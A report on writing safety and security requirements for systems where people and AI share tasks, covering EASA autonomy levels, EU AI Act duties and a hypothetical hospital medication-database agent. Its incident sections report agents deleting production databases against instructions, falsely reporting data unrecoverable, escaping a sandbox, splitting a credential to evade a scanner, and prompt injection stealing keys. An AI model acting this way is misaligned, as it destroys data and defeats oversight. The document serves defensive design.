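# Safety and security requirements for systems in which people and AI work together

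## What a human-AI collaboration system is and what a requirement does

In a human-AI collaboration system, a person and an AI component both contribute to one task, and each depends on what the other does. For example, an AI model lists possible diversion airports and a pilot picks one. A spam filter that deletes messages nobody ever reads is not such a system, because no person takes part in its task. The people who design, buy or regulate these systems write requirements, which state what the system must do or must never do. Some requirements guard against accidents and others against attackers. Both kinds are harder to write than they are for an ordinary machine, because an engineer can influence but not control how the person behaves, and a model that learned from data may respond in ways that no one specified.

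### Four cases

A robot arm might hold a car door in position while a worker fastens the hinges. A camera model estimates where the worker's hands are, and the controller slows the arm as the hands come near. The worker relies on the arm to stay in place, and the slowing works only if the model locates the hands correctly. A crushed hand would be an adverse consequence, which is the harm or loss that a requirement exists to prevent. A wrong decision about a patient or a leak of data would also be an adverse consequence.

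An AI system in a cockpit can advise the crew without controlling the aircraft. COMBI, a prototype from the European research project HAIKU, helps airline crews find another airport when a storm closes both the destination and the backup. On its own, a crew takes 12 to 15 minutes to find one, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. The pilots have to weigh remaining fuel, runway characteristics, ground-handling contracts and the passengers' onward journeys. COMBI suggests up to three airports in under a minute, and the crew can question the selection before choosing.

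A diagnostic aid also affects patients through somebody else's decision. Suppose a radiologist reads chest X-rays with software that marks possible tumours. If the radiologist accepts a false mark, or trusts a clean result and misses a tumour she would otherwise have seen, the patient suffers. Psychologists have run experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. A radiologist could avoid this bias by ignoring every mark, but then the software would not help her. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

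The last case is an invented hospital that keeps a database of every medicine it stocks, with the strength, unit, permitted dose and known interactions. The prescribing screens on the wards read from this database. Staff sometimes find faults in it, such as a duplicate entry, a missing unit or an interaction warning that points to the wrong drug. They file a fault report, which is handled by a software agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, databases or web services. The agent reads the report, inspects the records, drafts a correction and sends it with an explanation to the on-call engineer, who is a database specialist, not a pharmacist, and may be asleep when it arrives. If the engineer approves, the agent writes the change to the live database. This approval step is an approval gate, a point at which the AI may not go on until a person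 has agreed to the next action.

### How much authority the AI has

In the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority the person gives up to them. Authority here means the ability of the person or the AI to make decisions without the other's approval.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the person | Example |
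| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, augmentation | gathers or analyses information | full | sorting incoming information or predicting from it |
| 1B, assistance | supports a choice between options | full | suggesting a radio frequency that the user confirms or changes |
| 2A, cooperation | carries out actions, and may decide, under the person's direction | full | continuing an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
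| 2B, collaboration | decides and acts with some independence under supervision | partial | a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | decides and acts, while the person can step in after an alert | limited | a drone fleet whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | decides and acts with nobody involved | not applicable | no person takes part in the operation |

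A system's level is set by its most autonomous function, even if the system mostly advises and only sometimes acts on its own. The level stays the same throughout operation, and EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

EASA wrote the scale for aviation, but it applies to the hospital with little difficulty. The hospital's agent is at level 2A, which includes systems that carry out a course of action after a person has decided on it. If the hospital then lets the agent merge duplicate entries by itself while the engineer watches and can halt any merge, the system seems to be at 2B. If the engineer is told only about merges that set off an alert, the system is at 3A. Changing one setting can be enough to move the system to a new level, and a requirement written for the old level will not fit the new one.

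The step from level 2A to level 2B is the difficult one for someone writing requirements. EASA distinguishes the allocation scheme, which is all the tasks that either the person or the AI may hold, from the allocation pattern, which is the tasks the AI holds at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both levels. Designers also set the pattern in advance at 2A, but at 2B it changes in real time. In EASA's example of a 2B descent, the AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. The two may divide the work differently later, but no task is ever assigned to both at once.

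If either the person or the AI can do each of ten tasks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide the work. A 2A design uses a few of these divisions, and a tester can try each one. At 2B, any division the design permits may come up in flight, as may any switch between two of them. The requirements writer therefore also has to specify the handover, the transfer of control of a task from the AI to the person or back. EASA also expects the person and the AI at 2B to share an awareness of the situation and to communicate well enough to redistribute tasks. It expects neither at 2A, and it concedes that an AI-based system has only a representation of the situation, not awareness of it.

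*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold at the same point. Up to 2A, one can argue that AI is just more automation. Beyond 2A, the system shares tasks with pilots, negotiates with them and acts on its own initiative. Civil aviation had no such system when the paper appeared in April 2025. The line is blurry in practice, and the paper itself rates COMBI "2A/2B". Some difficulties also remain below the line, because pilots may be unable to follow the computation behind even a 1B suggestion.

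EASA is still extending the scale. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) lists a Level 0 for background analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision. A proposed third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until August (EASA, 2026), explores Level 3. These papers are guidance, separate from the draft rules that EASA published in November 2025.

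### From consequence to evidence

To write a requirement, the writer first identifies an adverse consequence, such as a patient at the hospital receiving ten times the intended dose, and then asks how the system could cause it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an adverse consequence without anyone intending it, such as a live database in which a dose limit has a misplaced decimal point. A threat is a way someone could deliberately cause an adverse consequence. For example, an attacker could file a fault report containing an instruction for the agent to raise the dose limit. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction.

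Safety and security requirements state what the system must do or must never do. Safety requirements are meant to prevent hazards from causing unintended harm, while security requirements are meant to prevent attackers from deliberately causing harm through the system.

Sometimes one constraint can address both the hazard and the threat. The hospital could require the database to refuse any dose limit above the maximum on a reference list that pharmacists maintain and the agent cannot edit. Preventing the agent from editing the list applies least privilege, the rule that a person or program holds only the access rights its present task needs. The hazard and the threat still require different tests. For the hazard, a tester can replay several years of past faults and count how many wrong limits get through. That count provides little evidence about the threat, because an attacker will use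 any input that works, however rare it is in ordinary traffic, so the tester has to search for such inputs.

Safety and security can also conflict. Locking an account after three failed logins keeps intruders out, but it may block an engineer who has to undo a dangerous change.

The writer must also specify what the system does when it cannot enforce a constraint, for example because the reference list is offline. The system needs a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold after a failure without causing harm. Switching off is not always safe. Wards need to look up doses at all hours, so the database should refuse changes but keep serving the last checked values. Similarly, a robot arm that freezes while pressing on a worker's hand is not in a safe state.

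The last step in the chain is the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) points out that assurance cases typically justify properties that somebody has already identified. A hazard that nobody listed will therefore usually be missing from the argument.

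### Rewriting "the operator shall oversee the AI"

Many people would agree to this sentence, but no tester could check it. A requirement is verifiable if a test or inspection can show whether the system meets it. Verifiability is one of the quality attributes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering. Mao and colleagues also list completeness, consistency, traceability, feasibility and reusability among these attributes.

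Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, correct, override or stop the AI while it is in use, and "oversee" could refer to any of these four. The sentence also does not identify the operator, the actions that need attention, the information the operator must see or what happens if the operator does nothing. The last omission matters because some systems act when they receive no response. ISA, another HAIKU prototype, proposes the order in which aircraft use a runway and implements it if the tower controller does not react within a short time. Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation separates acting once a person approves from acting once a veto period has run out, but "oversee" covers both. For a medication database, the hospital will want the AI not to act if the operator does not respond.

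A version that a tester can use might read:

> The agent shall write a change to the live medication database only after the on-call engineer has approved that exact change. The approval tool shall show the old value, the new value and the medicines affected before it accepts an answer. If no answer arrives within 15 minutes, the agent shall leave the record unchanged and alert the second on-call engineer.

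In a real specification, each of these sentences would have its own number, so a system could fail one and pass the others. The 15 minutes is invented; a real figure would depend on how long a fault can wait. To verify the first sentence, a tester submits changes with a valid approval, with no approval, with an expired one, with one for a different change, and with one the engineer gave before the agent altered the draft. The tester then compares the database log with the record of approvals, and the system fails if any write lacks a matching approval.

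Checking the other attributes reveals different mistakes. Traceability means that each sentence links back to the tenfold overdose, so anyone who later wants to delete a sentence can see what it protects against. Consistency fails if another requirement is to repair every fault within ten minutes, day or night. The requirement is infeasible if the agent sends 200 drafts a night to one person. If the hospital keeps the waiting time and the database name as parameters, it can reuse the text for its laboratory system.

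All this shows that the gate holds, but not whether the engineer understood what came through it. EASA likewise writes in its 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." A further requirement could set the share of planted dose errors that engineers must reject in a trial, but someone would still have to choose that share, since a standard for writing requirements cannot supply it. Mao and colleagues argue that requirements engineering has mature methods for safety and security but lacks comparable foundations for human oversight. They propose a method that traces each oversight requirement to a gap in responsibility. Expert raters scored its output above that of an established method on six of seven quality measures, but most of the participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method in an industrial project.

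### What automation leaves to the person

Bainbridge (1983) gave an older reason to doubt that human oversight is enough. In *Ironies of Automation*, she argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with what Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes as an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not eliminate. These tasks are largely watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Because the operator no longer does the easy, routine work, they lose the practice that kept up their skill. They then face the hardest situations with little recent experience, and need more training than before. This leads to the first of her ironies, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates: the more advanced the control system,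 the more crucial the operator's contribution.

Before the hospital bought its agent, the engineer repaired simple faults every week and learned by doing so how the tables fit together. Now the engineer reads the agent's drafts instead. One night the agent stops halfway through a batch of approved changes, and the engineer has to work out by hand which records are wrong, a task the approval gate does not help with.

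Technology can make taking over easier. FOCUS, a third HAIKU prototype, uses breathing, heart rate and skin conductance to detect when a sudden event has startled a pilot. The effect usually lasts about 20 seconds. FOCUS then compares where the pilot is looking with where the pilot should be looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. In two simulations of a lightning strike, it helped airline pilots regain awareness and control quickly. It restores attention, but the pilot must still be able to fly the aircraft.

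Engineers need practice to keep their skills, and a requirement can include it. Human Factors 101 suggests that dividing tasks differently from one situation to the next may work better than assigning each permanently to a person or machine. If the hospital's system did this in real time, it would move towards 2B, and somebody would have to specify all the handovers. A fixed rule that sends every tenth fault to the engineer, with no involvement from the agent, would avoid this. The system would stay at 2A, and an inspector could use the repair log to check that the rule was followed, although the hospital would have to find out for itself how many faults a month keep an engineer competent.

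## Listing the adverse consequences to prevent

A specification protects only against harms that its writer has thought of, so the work starts with a list of adverse consequences. For a human-AI collaboration system, the list should cover at least six categories: bodily injury; harm to third parties from wrong joint decisions; destructive or unauthorised actions in software; disclosure of information to an attacker or takeover of the system by one; loss of skill and wellbeing among the people involved; and harm for which nobody is accountable. If a category doesn't apply to a system, the writer should record why, so that a reviewer can challenge the reasoning.

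### Six categories, with cases

In November 2023 an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea grabbed a technician who was checking its sensor and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died in hospital. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. A list of possible injuries that covers only normal production would omit injuries to cleaners, visitors and technicians who come within the robot's reach to service it.

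Decisions made jointly by people and AI can harm people who take no part in them. In August 2026, a user in Australia asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user chose the goal and the assistant decided how to pursue it, but the customer who lost their place had no part in either decision. That loss was trivial, but a similar error on a hospital waiting list could delay a patient's treatment. A more familiar example of this kind of harm is when a radiologist accepts a wrong result from an AI system and the patient suffers for it.

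The best-known destructive action occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change production systems (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in plain language to change nothing, according to the Japanese technology site @IT in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* (roughly, "Stopped eleven times, yet the production database vanished"). The written instructions evidently did not block the agent's commands. Replit later began automatically separating development and production databases.

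The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand. A false report like this is dangerous because an owner who believes it may give up on data that still exists. It is also a reason to be careful with the agent's widely quoted apology, which attributed the deletion to panic. A language model generated that explanation too, and Lemkin could not check it.

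Destructive actions can cause downtime rather than data loss. @IT also describes an engineer at Amazon Web Services who used the coding agent Kiro to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting tool. Kiro had an operator's access rights and deleted the production environment to rebuild it. The cost-reporting tool was down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions.

An unauthorised action may not destroy anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI ran it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions asked for a pull request, a public proposal to change code on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding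 a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then opening the pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Closing the request could not undo the disclosure of the method. The AI followed ordinary text in a file over the user's instruction, as happens in prompt injection, but no attacker was involved. This account comes from OpenAI, which reports no outside investigation.

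Attackers can exploit the access that people give to agents. In an attack on Nx, a tool for managing large code repositories, malicious code directed AI agents on developers' machines to find and send out GitHub tokens and SSH keys, which are credentials that open other systems. @IT mentions this case and another, reported by the security company Kaspersky, in which an agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outsider. Both cases began with disclosure, but an attacker can use stolen credentials to take over the systems they open, so a list should include both disclosure and takeover.

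Harm to the people who work with the system develops more slowly and is not logged. One possible harm is loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres started using AI in colonoscopies, their doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies done without it than before, though a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. Exhaustion and fear of replacement are also harms, and are easy to overlook because staff rarely file incident reports about them.

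Finally, people may suffer a loss and never learn who or what was responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared from a production server weeks before its release. The backup also failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated, blamed "the human factor" and kept the details private. Both explanations could be true, since a person may have given an agent access it should not have had. Without the details, other production companies cannot tell what to change.

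### What the published lists cover and omit

A writer can also start from lists that others have made. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed research from journalism, management, education, healthcare and defence. They divide collaboration into four stages:

- In task allocation, people misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and delegate the wrong things, or nobody is sure who has authority.
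- In interaction, people struggle with opaque outputs, long explanations and too many plausible options.
- In feedback, the AI gives a poor indication of its uncertainty, or so many warnings that users ignore them.
- In adoption, which lasts for months or years, skills fade and responsibility blurs.

Across these stages, Ahmed and colleagues find six clusters of risk. Trust miscalibration is relying on the AI more or less than it deserves. Cognitive burden is the work of checking and interpreting its output. An accountability gap is uncertainty about who is responsible, and capability erosion is the loss of skill. Goal misalignment is when the AI optimises for something other than what people value. The sixth cluster, AI anxiety and technostress, is the strain of keeping up with the technology and fearing for one's job.

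Most of these clusters describe how a collaboration goes wrong, without naming the resulting harm. Trust miscalibration may lead to a missed tumour or to no harm at all. Capability erosion and technostress harm the worker and also cause later harm to others. The boundaries between clusters are also loose. Poor knowledge of one's own limits is a driver of trust miscalibration in the text but appears under capability erosion in a table of remedies. No cluster covers bodily injury, attackers or lost data.

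Cyber security agencies have produced a list with nearly the opposite gaps. In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on software agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It has five categories of risk, each with an invented scenario:

- Privilege: a procurement agent has broad access to finance and email. An attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses inherits that access and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate.
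- Design and configuration: a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so an attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour: an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" while it is there. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it.
- Structure: a small flaw in the way agents pass tasks to each other spreads until the whole system fails.
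- Accountability: several agents update a record together, the result is wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to find out which one caused the error.

These categories mainly identify where a weakness lies. The harms, such as stolen money and erased evidence, appear only in the scenarios. Although the guidance addresses critical infrastructure and defence, none of its five categories covers injury or effects on the skill or health of staff.

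The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger. Peter Slattery and colleagues released this database in 2024, and its first version had 777 risks taken from existing frameworks. A causal scheme classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A second scheme sorts the risks into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

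The repository has a separate scheme for causes, but its domains still mix causes (malicious actors), harms (discrimination) and settings where things go wrong (human-computer interaction). It also omits any risk that none of its source frameworks named.

| Adverse consequence | Ahmed and colleagues | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | MIT AI Risk Repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
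| Bodily injury | no cluster | no category | no domain of its own |
| Wrong joint decision that harms others | causes only: trust miscalibration, goal misalignment | partly, under behaviour | human-computer interaction; discrimination |
| Destructive or unauthorised action | no cluster | privilege, design, behaviour | AI system failures |
| Disclosure or takeover | no cluster | privilege, design, structure | privacy and security; malicious actors |
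| Lost skill and wellbeing | capability erosion; anxiety and technostress | no category | partly, under human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms |
| Nobody answers for the harm | accountability gap | accountability | partly, as a failure of governance |

To decide whether a borrowed entry is a cause or a consequence, a writer can suppose that it happened and nothing further followed, then ask whether anyone would be worse off. An access token with too much power is a cause and belongs in the hazard analysis, because nobody loses anything if the extra power is never used. A deleted database is a consequence even if no customer notices, because somebody has to rebuild it. An engineer who loses a skill she once had is also worse off, so her lost skill goes on the list of consequences, but the writer must examine it as a cause too.

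### How one failure leads to another

Ahmed and colleagues propose a model of how their six clusters contribute to one another. It starts with the task (its complexity and reversibility), the AI (its autonomy, opacity, reliability and speed) and the person (their expertise, mental load and knowledge of AI). These factors trigger one or more of the clusters, which trigger others and eventually worsen team performance or wellbeing. For example, a person with too much to check starts taking shortcuts and accepts output without reading it, so cognitive burden leads to trust miscalibration. After months of this, the person's skill declines, which lowers their confidence and makes them anxious. Anxious and exhausted people may then delegate even more to the AI, which starts the cycle again.

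In the model, a remedy can also cause harm. Detailed explanations are meant to help users judge an output, but an overloaded clinician may skim them and trust the AI more. Designers can instead force users to think before they see a recommendation, but this adds work and frustration. A requirement that reduces one consequence may therefore increase another, and a writer who has listed only one of them will miss the increase.

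Ahmed and colleagues built this conceptual model from existing literature, mostly from well-funded Western institutions, and they write that the strength and direction of the links "remain largely untested". Studies support some individual links, but nobody has traced a whole chain in a working team. A writer can use the links as prompts (could this overload lead to that error?) but has no basis for calculating probabilities from them.

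Failures spread differently through software. In the joint guidance's hypothetical scenario for structural risk, agents keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce made-up output, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which inserts harmful instructions and compromises a neighbouring agent. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes the agencies' conclusion that such risks "can interact in unpredictable ways".

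In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose customers include car-rental businesses. The agent was working at the time in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data.

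The agent ran into a credential problem and, while looking for a way round it, found an access token in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. The agent used it to send a delete command through an old programming interface that carried out deletions immediately. The same deletion on Railway's website would have been reversible for 48 hours. The command also affected the backups. The deletion disrupted PocketOS and its car-rental customers until Railway recovered the data.

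The chain depended on all of these conditions: a token on disk, too much access, a command with no delay, and backups tied to the data they protected. A specification could have broken the chain by ruling out any one of them, even if its writer could not predict what the agent would do. One incident cannot show how common such chains are, but it is a better basis for requirements than a diagram of general tendencies because engineers can change each link. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups.

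The chain also ended in a dispute about responsibility. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder of PocketOS blamed Railway more than Cursor, because the interface required no confirmation and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. He also concedes that the token creation process did not make clear how much access a token gave.

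Sometimes no single step in a chain looks wrong. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked the company's model from using a credential to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. The list should name outcomes ("private solutions leave the server") as well as forbidden actions ("sends a credential"), because an agent may reach the outcome by actions nobody thought to forbid.

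### The hospital's list

The medication database can contribute to bodily injury if the engineer approves a bad dose limit that the agent drafted, or if a deletion leaves a ward unable to look up a dose. The list therefore has two entries for injury, one for death or lasting harm and one for harm that heals, and no separate entry for wrong joint decisions. Disclosure of patient information is also relevant, because the agent reads nurses' reports, and a nurse who reports a missing interaction warning may well describe the patient it nearly harmed.

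The losses below are ranked by severity, then by how hard they are to reverse. Remaining ties are in no particular order. The severity scale is invented; a hospital would normally use its own. A score of 4 means death or lasting injury, 3 means an injury that heals or another serious harm to a patient, 2 means harm to staff or to the hospital's ability to work, and 1 means inconvenience. Each score covers only the loss itself, and the last column lists what may follow from it.

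| | Adverse consequence | Severity | Reversibility | Can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | A patient dies or suffers lasting injury because a screen showed a wrong dose limit or lacked a warning | 4 | none | |
| C2 | Patient details from a fault report reach an outsider | 3 | none | |
| C3 | A patient suffers harm that heals, after a wrong dose or because a ward could not look one up | 3 | partial | |
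| C4 | Nobody can establish who or what made a harmful change | 2 | none, once the records are gone | C1, if the cause persists |
| C5 | The agent or an attacker deletes or overwrites live records | 2 | none, until the hospital has restored a copy in a drill | C1, C3 |
| C6 | An attacker controls the agent's access, and every record becomes suspect | 2 | partial: new credentials end the access, but pharmacists must recheck the records | C1 to C5 |
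| C7 | Engineers can no longer repair the database by hand | 2 | partial: months of practice | C3 |
| C8 | Nightly approvals exhaust the on-call engineers | 2 | partial: rest and a shorter queue | C1, C7 |
| C9 | A faulty record waits until morning for repair | 1 | full | C1, if the fault is in a dose limit |

C5 has a pessimistic score because similar deletions have ended differently, depending on whether a usable copy existed. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, but the Swedish producers did not recover their edit. In December 2025, a coding agent asked to tidy up an old project erased a user's entire home directory beyond recovery, a case that @IT also lists. The hospital should therefore treat a deletion as permanent until it has restored the database from a separate copy. After that, C5 can move below C8.

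C6 can lead to five other entries, more than any other row, so a writer with limited time should probably deal with it straight after C1, even though its severity alone would place it in the middle of the table. The evidence for the last column is uneven. PocketOS shows that a deletion can disrupt a service that other people depend on, as in the step from C5 to C3. The step from C8 to C1, in which a tired engineer approves a wrong dose, is plausible but depends largely on the kind of link that Ahmed and colleagues say still needs testing.

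The table has no column for likelihood because the hospital has no record of such an agent in use, and press reports leave out the less dramatic cases. It also doesn't show how many people a failure affects. A wrong dose limit appears on every ward at once, so C1 could affect several patients before anyone notices. Pharmacists and ward nurses should set these scores with the engineer, who knows the tables but not what a tenfold dose of a given drug does.

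Because of C1, the hospital also has to consider whether the agent should have this job at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out a task where an error can kill a patient. The hospital could restrict the agent to faults that do not involve doses or interactions, such as duplicate entries with identical contents. If it also wants the agent to draft dose corrections, it has to explain in its assurance case why the approval gate and the pharmacists' reference list are enough to prevent C1.

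## Gathering the requirements already in law, standards and published catalogues

The hospital has nine losses to prevent and only a few draft requirements. Before its writer derives new ones, it makes sense to collect the requirements that lawmakers, regulators and researchers have already written. The law comes first because a supplier may not sell a system that breaks it. Published catalogues are not binding, but they go into more detail about how a person and an AI share a task.

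### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it at work. For the medication database, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Articles 9, 14 and 15 set requirements for the provider, and Article 26 sets requirements for the deployer.

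Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An engineer approving drafts without reading them is probably such misuse. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual therefore cannot replace a safeguard that the provider could have built. The provider must also choose metrics and thresholds before testing the system against them.

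Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and it breaks oversight into five abilities. The person must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

This is more precise than "the operator shall oversee the AI", but only some of it can be tested as written. A tester can press a stop button and time the halt. To test whether an engineer stays aware of automation bias, someone first has to choose a task and a pass mark, and a provider might argue that a sentence in the manual is enough to comply. Reversing an output also depends on having backups, as the database deletions of 2025 and 2026 showed.

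Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with it. The security requirements list several attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model err. They do not mention prompt injection by name, but the general duty to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's outputs seems to cover it.

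Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it appears to present a risk. An employer must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at their workplace. The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital would struggle to show this for dose corrections, because the engineer who approves them is not a pharmacist.

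These are the duties as the EU adopted them in 2024, and it has since amended the Act. Anyone copying wording from the Act into a specification should check it against *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke that shows additions in green and deletions in red.

### When the duties apply, and to whom

The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties, including all four articles. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, the start date moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

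Late standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity, so they do not have to argue from scratch that a system's accuracy or oversight is "appropriate". In the Omnibus, the European Union attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to the late arrival of these standards and of national authorities. It tells the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time but sets no date for the standards. Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers of AI-enabled machinery to assess risks in the meantime using current technical standards, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

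A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus leaves open whether replacing the language model inside an agent, which suppliers may do several times a year, is a significant change.

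A milder duty, which already applies whatever a system's risk level, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The European Union added in the Omnibus that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. The hospital would meet this duty by training its engineers, even if some of them still misjudged the agent's drafts.

It is hard to say whether the hospital's agent is high-risk. One way an AI system can be high-risk is as a safety component of a product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, if that product needs an assessment by an outside body. The hospital would have to establish whether its prescribing software is a device of this kind, whether the agent is part of it, and whether the agent is a safety component.

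The Omnibus tried to narrow the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the law's explanatory recitals exclude systems used solely for automation or convenience. A supplier could therefore argue that the agent only automates repairs. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, and an agent that can write a tenfold dose limit seems to fit. Until guidance or a court settles such cases, the hospital would be prudent to write its requirements as if the four articles applied.

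### Machinery and aircraft

The robot arm's camera model is a clearer case because its purpose is to keep the arm away from the worker's hands. But most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly, because the European Union moved the 2023 Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I, where medical devices remain, to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B.

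Freshfields, another law firm, counts this exclusion among the most contentious points of the negotiations. Its supporters argued that applying the Act on top of existing safety law would duplicate rules and hinder innovation. The Omnibus is inconsistent about whether the Act duplicates product law. According to one recital, the two might overlap. According to another, the Act's high-risk requirements address risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and attacks on models, without duplicating product law.

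To close the gap, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's list of essential health and safety requirements. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They don't have to reflect Article 26, which requires oversight to be given to competent people. A car factory may therefore never have that duty under the Act, although it still has an employer's duties under workplace safety law.

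The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to its corrected text, so it could apply for about eighteen months without the additions. Even without them, it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, and a machine whose behaviour evolves must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress of working beside the machine. For specific distances and forces, they use standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but those are late, so manufacturers are waiting for them too.

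Aviation also gets its AI requirements through its own rules. When the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components under the EU's basic aviation regulation, it must take Articles 8 to 15 into account. This instruction has no deadline and is looser than the one for machinery, where the new requirements must "ensure" that the articles "are reflected".

EASA is responsible for drafting the rules. Its terms of reference for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, generic means of compliance and guidance, and adaptations for each aviation domain. The rules to be amended range from pilot licensing and air traffic management to ground handling and information security. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from November 2025, contains the generic part, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply it to the individual domains. The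 notice is a consultation draft, so nobody has to comply with it.

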